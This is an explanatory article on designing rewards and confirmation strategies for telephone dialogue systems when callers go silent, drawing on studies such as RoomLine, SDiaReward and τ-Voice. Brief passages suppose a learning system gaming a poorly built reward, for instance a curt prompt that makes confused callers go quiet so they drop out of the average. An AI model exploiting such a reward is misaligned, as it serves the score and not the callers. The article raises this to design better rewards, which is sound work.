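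The drawback of the cautious rule is that the labelled turns are not a random sample. They come from callers who gave simple answers to explicit questions, and Bohus and Rudnicky found that this selection made the bus model worse. Developers still have to deal with the unlabelled turns as missing data, but at least the system has not counted them as successes.

### When to insist on a spoken yes

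Asking the caller to say yes to every detail is slow. If a booking has eight details, and each question and its answer take four seconds together, confirming them takes about half a minute, even though most are already right. Krahmer and colleagues also note that users may find the extra turns annoying.

One solution is to ask only when the system is unsure. In the RoomLine study, the system usually accepted a detail without confirmation if its confidence was above 0.8, confirmed it implicitly between 0.5 and 0.8, and asked for explicit confirmation below 0.5. To collect data, it chose at random a fifth of the time. These thresholds reflect how likely a mistake is, but not how much harm it would do.

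The cost of a mistake can enter the decision through a simple rule. Let q be the chance that the detail is wrong, g the extra share of mistakes that an explicit question catches, L the time the caller loses through an uncaught mistake, and a the time it takes to ask. Asking is worthwhile when

q·g·L > a

RoomLine's callers corrected 90% of mistakes after an explicit question and 48% after an implicit confirmation, so g, the difference between the unrounded rates, is about 0.41. If one detail in ten is wrong and asking takes four seconds, asking breaks even when L, the time lost to an uncorrected mistake, is 4 / (0.10 × 0.41), or about 98 seconds. A caller who hears Friday's train times instead of Saturday's can ask again in 20 seconds, so the system may as well state the day and carry on. The system should ask when booking an engineer's visit, because a caller who takes the wrong day off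 work loses far more than 98 seconds.

The result also depends on whether the caller can undo the mistake. RoomLine's callers corrected another 49 of the 229 wrong implicit confirmations later in the call, bringing the share corrected to 70%. These late corrections count too if nothing takes effect until the end of the call. The advantage of an explicit question then falls to about 0.20, and asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would waste more than about 200 seconds. A system can therefore ask fewer questions if it delays the booking until the caller has heard a summary.

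When a mistake is permanent, even a small risk justifies asking the caller to confirm. If one detail in a hundred is wrong and can't be corrected later, the system should ask whenever a mistake would be worse for the caller than losing about 16 minutes. Sending £500 to the wrong account is worse than that for almost anyone. Explicit questions still left a tenth of RoomLine's errors uncorrected, so for a large payment the system might ask the caller to repeat the amount, which is the strongest evidence on Clark and Schaefer's list.

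The rule weighs mistakes but doesn't replace consent that the law requires, so a charge may need a spoken yes however high the system's confidence is. The rule also works only if somebody is listening. RoomLine's 48% came from callers who were taking part in the conversation, and the figure is zero when the caller has put the phone down and walked away.

If the line is completely silent, the system should ask again or take only actions the caller can undo at no charge. The heating company's assistant could hold the Friday slot without charging the fee and log "Friday offered, no reply, held until 6 p.m." When the caller comes back with the card, the assistant can ask "Is Friday all right? There's a £60 call-out fee", and book the engineer if the caller says yes.

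## Rewards that allow for several causes of silence

A reward that gives every silence the same score will be wrong for some of them. Subtracting a point for each silence penalizes the system when a caller goes to look for a bank card. If silence always counts as agreement, the system gets credit even when the caller has left the room. A designer could instead estimate how likely each cause is and average the scores for those causes, weighted by likelihood.

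### A score for each cause

Let x stand for what the record shows about a silence, such as the question before it and the caller's words after it. P(c | x) is the probability of cause c given that evidence, and s(c) is the score the silence deserves if c is the cause. The expected score is

score(x) = Σ P(c | x) · s(c)

where the sum runs over the possible causes.

Suppose a system says "Please read me your account number" and the caller says nothing before the timer expires. (The percentages are invented.)

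| Cause | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the number | 70% | 0 |
| Confused by the question | 15% | −1 |
| Attending to something else | 10% | 0 |
| Dead line | 5% | Excluded |

A dead line is no evidence about the prompt, so the designer excludes that case and divides by the remaining 95%. The expected score is −0.15 / 0.95, or about −0.16, compared with −1 under a fixed penalty.

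Few callers need to go and find something before answering an open question such as "What seems to be the problem?", but more of them may not know what kind of answer the system wants. If 50% of silent callers are confused, 35% are thinking, 10% are busy with something else and 5% have a dead line, the expected score is −0.50 / 0.95, or about −0.53. This is more than three times the penalty for the same length of silence in the previous example.

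A penalty of 0.16 is low enough to avoid the mistake in the earlier comparison of two policies, where a penalty of 1 gave the higher score to the policy that solved fewer calls. It is only just low enough if every search triggers three timeouts, so the reward should count each silence once, even if the timer expires several times during it.

The scores are judgements. If a silence scores 0 when the caller is searching for a number, the system is not penalised for requesting one it could have found from the caller's telephone number. A separate penalty for taking up the caller's time would discourage such requests.

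An average penalty for each question is still too crude to train on. Suppose 1,000 callers on live lines go silent at the account-number question, and 158 of them are confused. Better wording that prevents 100 of the confused silences should earn 100 points. If every silence at that question scores −0.158, the better wording earns only about 16 points, the same as a change that prevents 100 silences from callers who are looking for their number. To distinguish between these changes, the reward has to use evidence from each call.

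The reward can also depend on what the caller says after the silence, because training happens later. Suppose that when callers speak, 90% of those who were searching read out digits, compared with 50% of those who were busy and 30% of those who were confused. Multiplying each share by the starting probability of that cause gives 0.63 for searching, 0.05 for busy and 0.045 for confused, which total 0.725. If the caller reads out digits, the chance that they were confused is 0.045 / 0.725, or 6%, and the score is −0.06. Now suppose the caller instead asks "Which number?", as 40% of confused callers do, 10% of busy ones and 2% of those who were searching. The chance that they were confused is then 71%, and the score is −0.71.

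### Silence as missing feedback

The formula uses probabilities that can't be estimated from an ordinary log. Suppose 1,000 callers hear a question, 700 answer before the timeout and 300 are silent. Of the 700, 35 say something that shows they were confused. The total number of confused callers could be anywhere from 35, if none of the silent callers were confused, to 335, if all of them were. The log would be the same in either case, and collecting more calls of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

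Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. A caller's silence can be missing feedback of this kind. If confused callers are more likely than others to say nothing, judging the prompt only by the callers who speak makes it look better than it is. A short timeout causes a similar problem by cutting off late answers, but the log at least records how long the caller had waited before the cutoff.

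*Feedback by Design* (2026) describes participants whose chatbot drifted off topic and stayed there after they corrected it. They tended to withdraw instead of giving more precise feedback, so the chatbot got less information when it was doing badly. Callers may be less free to withdraw in the middle of a task, but a developer can't assume that unhappy callers will say so.

Three common ways to handle the silent calls are to drop them, give them a fixed score, or model the cause of the silence. The table compares these methods on the 1,000 calls above, assuming that 45 of the 300 silent callers were confused and 15 had dead lines. A confused caller scores −1 and any other caller scores 0, so the true average over the 985 live calls is −80 / 985, or −0.081.

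| Treatment of the silent calls | Average score |
|---|---|
| Drop them | −0.050 |
| Give each one −1 | −0.335 |
| Give each one 0 | −0.035 |
| Model the cause, with confusion correctly put at 15% | −0.081 |
| Model the cause, with confusion wrongly put at 30% | −0.127 |

Dropping silent calls from the average assumes that silent callers resemble those who spoke. It also gives a learning system a bad incentive. If a curt prompt makes confused callers go quiet instead of asking "what?", their calls leave the average and the score improves. Dropping is reasonable for silences unrelated to the prompt, such as those caused by a network fault, provided that the developer has not counted frustrated hang-ups among them.

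A fixed score is simple but accurate only when nearly all silences have the same cause. Modelling the cause gives the right average if the probabilities are right. In this example, even an estimate that doubles the probability of confusion comes much closer to that average than a fixed −1, but only about as close as a fixed 0, so a careless model isn't necessarily an improvement.

People who train virtual agents provide a tested example of modelling silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to teach an agent simple behaviours by rewarding or punishing its actions. Trainers often did neither. The researchers gave the chance of no feedback as

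P(none | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(none | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Here ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges the action. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they consider right, and μ₋ after one they consider wrong.

A trainer who usually rewards right actions and ignores wrong ones might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This trainer is silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions were equally likely beforehand, silence means an 86% chance that the action was wrong. With a trainer who has the opposite habit, silence means an 86% chance that the action was right, and with one who nearly always responds to both, it gives no evidence either way.

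In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones. Trainers responded to both in 93 sessions, mainly punished in six, and gave little feedback of any kind in three. An agent could infer its trainer's habit during the session, and in online studies the researchers' algorithms needed less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as a number to maximise.

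Similarly, some callers ask "what?" when they are lost and others go quiet. If a caller asked for clarification at the second question but says nothing at the fifth, confusion is a less likely explanation than it would be for someone who never asks. But the trainers knew they were teaching and were watching the agent, while a caller isn't there to teach and may be in another room.

The mix of causes can also change when the system does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found in an experiment with a virtual dog that people tended to praise an action if the dog had behaved badly before, and to criticise the same action otherwise. Trainers also give less feedback as training goes on, which could be a response to the learner's progress or a result of fatigue. Probabilities estimated from last year's prompts may similarly be wrong for this year's, so an operator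 has to estimate them again after a substantial change.

### Reading behaviour before scoring it

Web search offers a test of the two-step approach, in which a model first interprets an ambiguous action and then scores the user's satisfaction. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. A user who spends more than 30 seconds on one of the pages listed below the summary may have found the summary inadequate, or it may have been good enough to make them curious.

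The researchers trained a language model to explain each action, label it as positive, negative or neutral, and only then predict the user's rating on a five-point scale. They used 6,589 records from a commercial search engine and 554 from a laboratory study, all rated by the people who did the searches. The method predicted ratings better than the alternatives on both sets.

During training, the model was also rewarded for interpreting the influential actions correctly. Without this reward, it could have misread every action and still guessed the right rating, and training would have reinforced its bad reasoning. A reward model for telephone calls could fail in the same way if it predicted the overall score well from recognition errors and call length but misread every silence.

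The method needs users' own ratings to learn from, which the search engine collected with a pop-up questionnaire. People who ignored the questionnaire presumably left no rating, so the problem of missing feedback remains. A silent caller may also provide only background noise, without the clicks that searchers leave.

### Finding out why a caller was silent

The caller's next words are the easiest evidence to collect about the cause of a silence. Digits suggest the caller was looking for the number, "which number?" suggests confusion, and "sorry, someone was at the door" shows that the caller was interrupted. But if the system has spoken in the meantime, the caller's words partly reflect what it said. A confused caller who hears "it's in the blue box" and then reads out the number gives the same reply as one who was searching all along.

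Software that classifies the caller's words adds its own bias. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a model judge from a user's next message whether its previous action was right. The model's instructions list "no" and "don't" as typical signs of negative feedback and moving on to the next stage as a positive sign. If the message sounds neutral, the model should lean towards negative. It could easily misclassify a caller who returns with "No, it's all right, I've got it here" as giving negative feedback. Callers who return after looking for something tend to sound neutral, so this default amounts to giving their silence a fixed score.

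The system can also ask "Are you still looking?" A "yes" shows that somebody is there and is good evidence of a search, though weaker than it seems. A caller who didn't understand may say "yes" to save face, and another may only mean "yes, I'm here". Asking "Are you still looking, or shall I explain where to find it?" makes it easier to admit to needing help. Either question interrupts people who are thinking, so an operator who wants the answers as training data should ask only a random sample of silent callers.

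A system can also give silence a meaning in advance. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which Cederborg and others told some trainers that the learner would take their silence as approval and others that it would take it as disapproval. The learner had to interpret silence accordingly to perform well. A telephone system could say "Take your time, or say 'help' if you're stuck." Silence would then be somewhat better evidence that the caller is searching for something, because a confused caller could easily have asked for help. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the general argument for robots, that someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it, and that this choice is informative. This holds only if the person knew about the alternative. If a caller put the phone down before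 the system offered help, their silence doesn't show that they chose to refuse it.

The outcome of the call is available for every caller and is hard to fake. If the caller gives the number after 30 seconds and the booking goes through, the silence probably did no harm. The outcome is weaker evidence of why the caller was silent. A confused caller may guess correctly, and a caller who was looking for the number may fail because the system hung up. If a call has four silences and ends badly, it is also unclear which silence, if any, was a symptom of the trouble.

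A repeat call can help correct some of these mistakes. Someone who rings back ten minutes later and reads out the account number at once was probably looking for it during the first call. But linking calls by telephone number mixes up people who share a phone, and the second call may concern something else. Callers who give up don't ring back, so the absence of a repeat call counts as missing feedback too.

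Human listeners can use evidence that a log omits, such as muttering, a second voice or the sound of a drawer. They still have to guess the caller's state of mind, and knowing how the call ended can bias that guess. Agreement between listeners is limited evidence that they are right, since two people can make the same wrong guess about a muted phone. When two raters looked for the first serious error in 91 failed simulations for *τ-Voice*, their labels matched in 84% of cases, even with the whole record to examine. The cause of a silence is likely to be harder to identify than such an error.

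Labelling about 200 randomly chosen silences is enough to estimate a 15% share of confused callers to within five percentage points, provided the labels are right. If labellers skip the silences they can't interpret, the sample is no longer random and the estimate will describe only the silences that are easy to interpret.

Researchers have tried methods similar to two of these on real calls. Bohus and Rudnicky took training labels from callers' replies to explicit confirmations, and Schmitt and colleagues had listeners rate recorded bus enquiries. Neither study measured the cause of a silence, and using a check question, a repeat call or an announced meaning for silence to identify that cause is a proposal.

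### What an open line picks up

When a caller puts the phone down to look for a card, the line stays open. Software that listens for sounds of searching, such as a drawer opening, also picks up the television, an argument in the next room and the caller muttering card digits. Visitors and children who are overheard did not make the call. Even the caller, who may have heard that the company records calls for training, probably took that to mean the conversation rather than background sounds in the home.

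The system has to listen for the caller's return, but it can do that with voice activity detection and discard the sound immediately. Working out why the caller left requires analysing the sounds in the room, and training a reward model usually requires keeping the recording as well. An operator could reduce the intrusion by converting the audio into a brief label ("rustling, 12 seconds") and deleting the recording. Nobody could then check whether the label was right, and some labels are themselves sensitive. Laboured breathing may reveal an illness, and a second voice shows that the caller wasn't alone.

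Researchers who work with public recordings already take some of these precautions. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model partly from YouTube conversations. They plan to release the labels and scripts but not the audio, in part because speech can identify the speaker. A billing line has more reason to be careful because its callers did not publish their conversations. For most purposes, asking the caller a short question is less intrusive than using the background sound from their home.

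### Timeouts varied at random

An operator can measure how the length of a timeout affects calls without finding out why any particular caller was silent. Suppose it randomly assigns each of 2,000 callers a timeout of either 7 or 20 seconds. The short timeout produces 400 no-input events and the long one 150. Because the assignment is random, the two groups contain roughly the same mix of confused, searching and distracted people. If 76% of calls in the 7-second group and 80% in the 20-second group end with the problem solved, the four-point difference is an estimate of the effect of waiting longer, subject to sampling error.

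Ordinary logs can't separate the effects of reprompts from those of a caller's existing difficulties, because callers who were already struggling may trigger more reprompts. When callers are randomly assigned to different timeout settings, differences between the groups come from the timer and the system's response to it. Comparing silent and talkative callers within a group still mixes the two effects.

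The experiment can also test a model that estimates why callers are silent. If the model classifies 80% of silent callers as searching, but only 30% of them answer without help in the next half-minute, either the searches are very long or the model has misclassified confused callers as searching. More evidence, such as a sample of check questions, could then show which explanation is right.

Random timeouts can also mislead. An average gain of four points may combine a ten-point gain from callers who were searching with a six-point loss from callers who needed help. The results apply only to the prompts in use at the time. Some callers also have to wait 20 seconds for help, so the long timeout needs a limit, and emergency lines should not run such a trial.

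An operator choosing between two or three timer settings can compare finished calls directly, which is better than using any reward for silence. A system that writes its own prompts and decides when to speak has far too many choices to test one at a time, so it needs a reward that can score situations nobody has tested.

### Reward models that listen to the whole conversation

Two reward models published in 2026 score recorded speech instead of a log, so in principle they could distinguish a caller who is searching for something from a dead line, but neither learned to do so.

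SDiaReward takes in a conversation of several turns and produces one number. Its training data are pairs in which one version is better by definition. In most pairs, the better version is a real recording and the worse one a synthetic copy of the same words. In the rest, both versions are synthetic, and the better one has the looser style of speech, with fillers and fragments, while the other sounds written. Training widens the difference in score between the two by minimising

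−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where r is the model's score and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The collection has 13,356 pairs, drawn from YouTube podcasts and interviews, acted television dialogue, studio recordings and written scenarios. None of it comes from a service line.

On held-out pairs, the model picked the better version 96.7% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who judged a random sample agreed with the official label only 76.7% of the time. The model has evidently learned the labelling rule very well, perhaps better than listeners' preferences.

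Silence hardly appears in the data because the researchers kept only conversations in which the two sides strictly alternate. This excludes any prompt followed by a reprompt with nothing from the caller in between. The researchers also cut or padded the audio to 30 seconds, and a caller could spend that long looking for a bill. Scores can't be compared across types of recording either. Real YouTube clips scored around 0.8, while real studio clips had a median of about −0.24, although both were the better clips in their pairs. A company that used such a score on its calls might end up rewarding them based on the type of telephone line.

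The other model, from *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to the problem because it evaluates timing. It receives the two sides of a conversation on separate tracks, writes one analysis of what the system said and another of when it spoke, then gives a score of 1 if both were acceptable and 0 otherwise. Its training data consisted mostly of synthetic dialogues (6,361, or about 146 hours), with 389 real samples added.

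| Test set | Number of dialogues | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similar to the training data | 273 | 98.5% |
| Real, between people | 53 | 86.8% |
| Real, between a person and a machine | 44 | 77.3% |

In the last row, which is the one that matters for a telephone service, the trained model judged 34 of 44 dialogues correctly and GPT-4o judged 30 correctly. The difference of four dialogues could be due to chance. The real training samples clearly helped, since the model judged only 25 of the same 44 dialogues correctly (56.8%) without them.

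The model's list of timing errors includes replying too slowly and speaking during a user's natural pause, which would cover an agent that talks over "my number is… four seven one". The list has no category for a caller who takes too long. Chen and colleagues define pauses as conversation analysts do, so an unanswered prompt would count as the system pausing. The written analysis of timing could include a sentence such as "the caller is probably looking for the number", but somebody would have to supply examples with that label.

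Neither research group has yet trained a dialogue system with its reward model. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained speech systems on several rewards together, using 165,700 preference pairs built from recorded telephone conversations between people. The rewards covered how well the reply made sense, its sound quality, intelligibility and emotion, but none concerned a caller who says nothing. The paper also describes earlier work by Wu and others that learned from real users of a deployed full-duplex system. They transcribed the conversations and had a language model judge them. This approach is much closer to live calls, but a plain transcript omits how long anyone was silent.

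### Simulated callers who have everything to hand

Developers can't try every half-trained policy on real customers, so they test on simulated ones. The simulated callers in *τ-Voice* normally reply after one second of silence from the agent. The paper acknowledges that they have "perfect memory and instantaneous tool calls" and are more patient than real users. The simulation also doesn't make them leave the conversation for half a minute to find a number.

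The simulated callers do say "hold on" or "give me a moment". The program inserts these phrases to represent a caller talking to somebody else. It inserts them at random times, along with coughs and sneezes, at an average of 0.7 a minute in total. The benchmark counts a reply within two seconds as an error. In one sample call, the customer says "Give me a moment" while the agent is confirming an exchange, and the benchmark penalizes the agent for stopping to say "Sure, take your time". That is defensible if the customer was talking to someone else in the room, but an agent that hears only the words can't tell. On a billing line, the same phrase often comes from a caller who is looking for the bill. If a developer used this score as a reward, the agent would learn to ignore the phrase, even though it is the most useful thing a caller can say while searching.

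*τ-Voice* delayed the caller's replies by five seconds and found no adverse effect on the agents. This is reassuring for short delays, but five seconds is shorter than the default no-input timeout on many platforms.

In *Prompts versus Rules*, Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) checked whether simulated callers behave as their designers intended, and found that they depart from their instructions. In 20 *τ-Voice* conversations with 346 agent turns, the callers interrupted 219 times and gave only 13 backchannels such as "mm-hmm". The audit covered interruptions, backchannels and disfluencies such as "um". It excluded pauses because they depend on the speech synthesiser, and it did not examine long silences. It also did not compare the simulated callers with real ones, so it does not show how far their behaviour differs from that of people.

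In its experiments, GPT-4o mini produced 33 fillers per 1,000 words when asked for disfluencies in roughly half its sentences, and 35 when asked for them in most sentences. A simple program that inserted fillers by rule gave much finer control. Telling a simulated caller to "sometimes go quiet to look for the number" may therefore give little control over its silences, and long silences probably also need a program that imposes them.

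If simulated callers never look anything up, what a policy would learn about silence depends on the silences that remain. If the only long ones come from crashed or finished simulations, waiting is never rewarded, and the policy would learn to reprompt at once or hang up because there is nobody to interrupt. If long silences never occur, training doesn't shape the response to them, so when a real caller goes to find a bill, the model responds as it would have before training.

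Adding searches to the simulator should not be difficult. *τ-Voice* runs on audio time stamps rather than in real time, so a 40-second silence need not take 40 seconds to simulate. The simulator would also have a record of why each caller went quiet, so it could give the exact score for that cause, whereas a real call allows only an estimate. But its designer would have to decide how many callers search, how long they take and how many are confused. If 70% of the simulated silences are searches and the true figure is 40%, the policy will leave too many confused callers waiting. Those proportions have to come from real calls, for instance a small random sample in which callers get a long timeout and are asked afterwards what they were doing.
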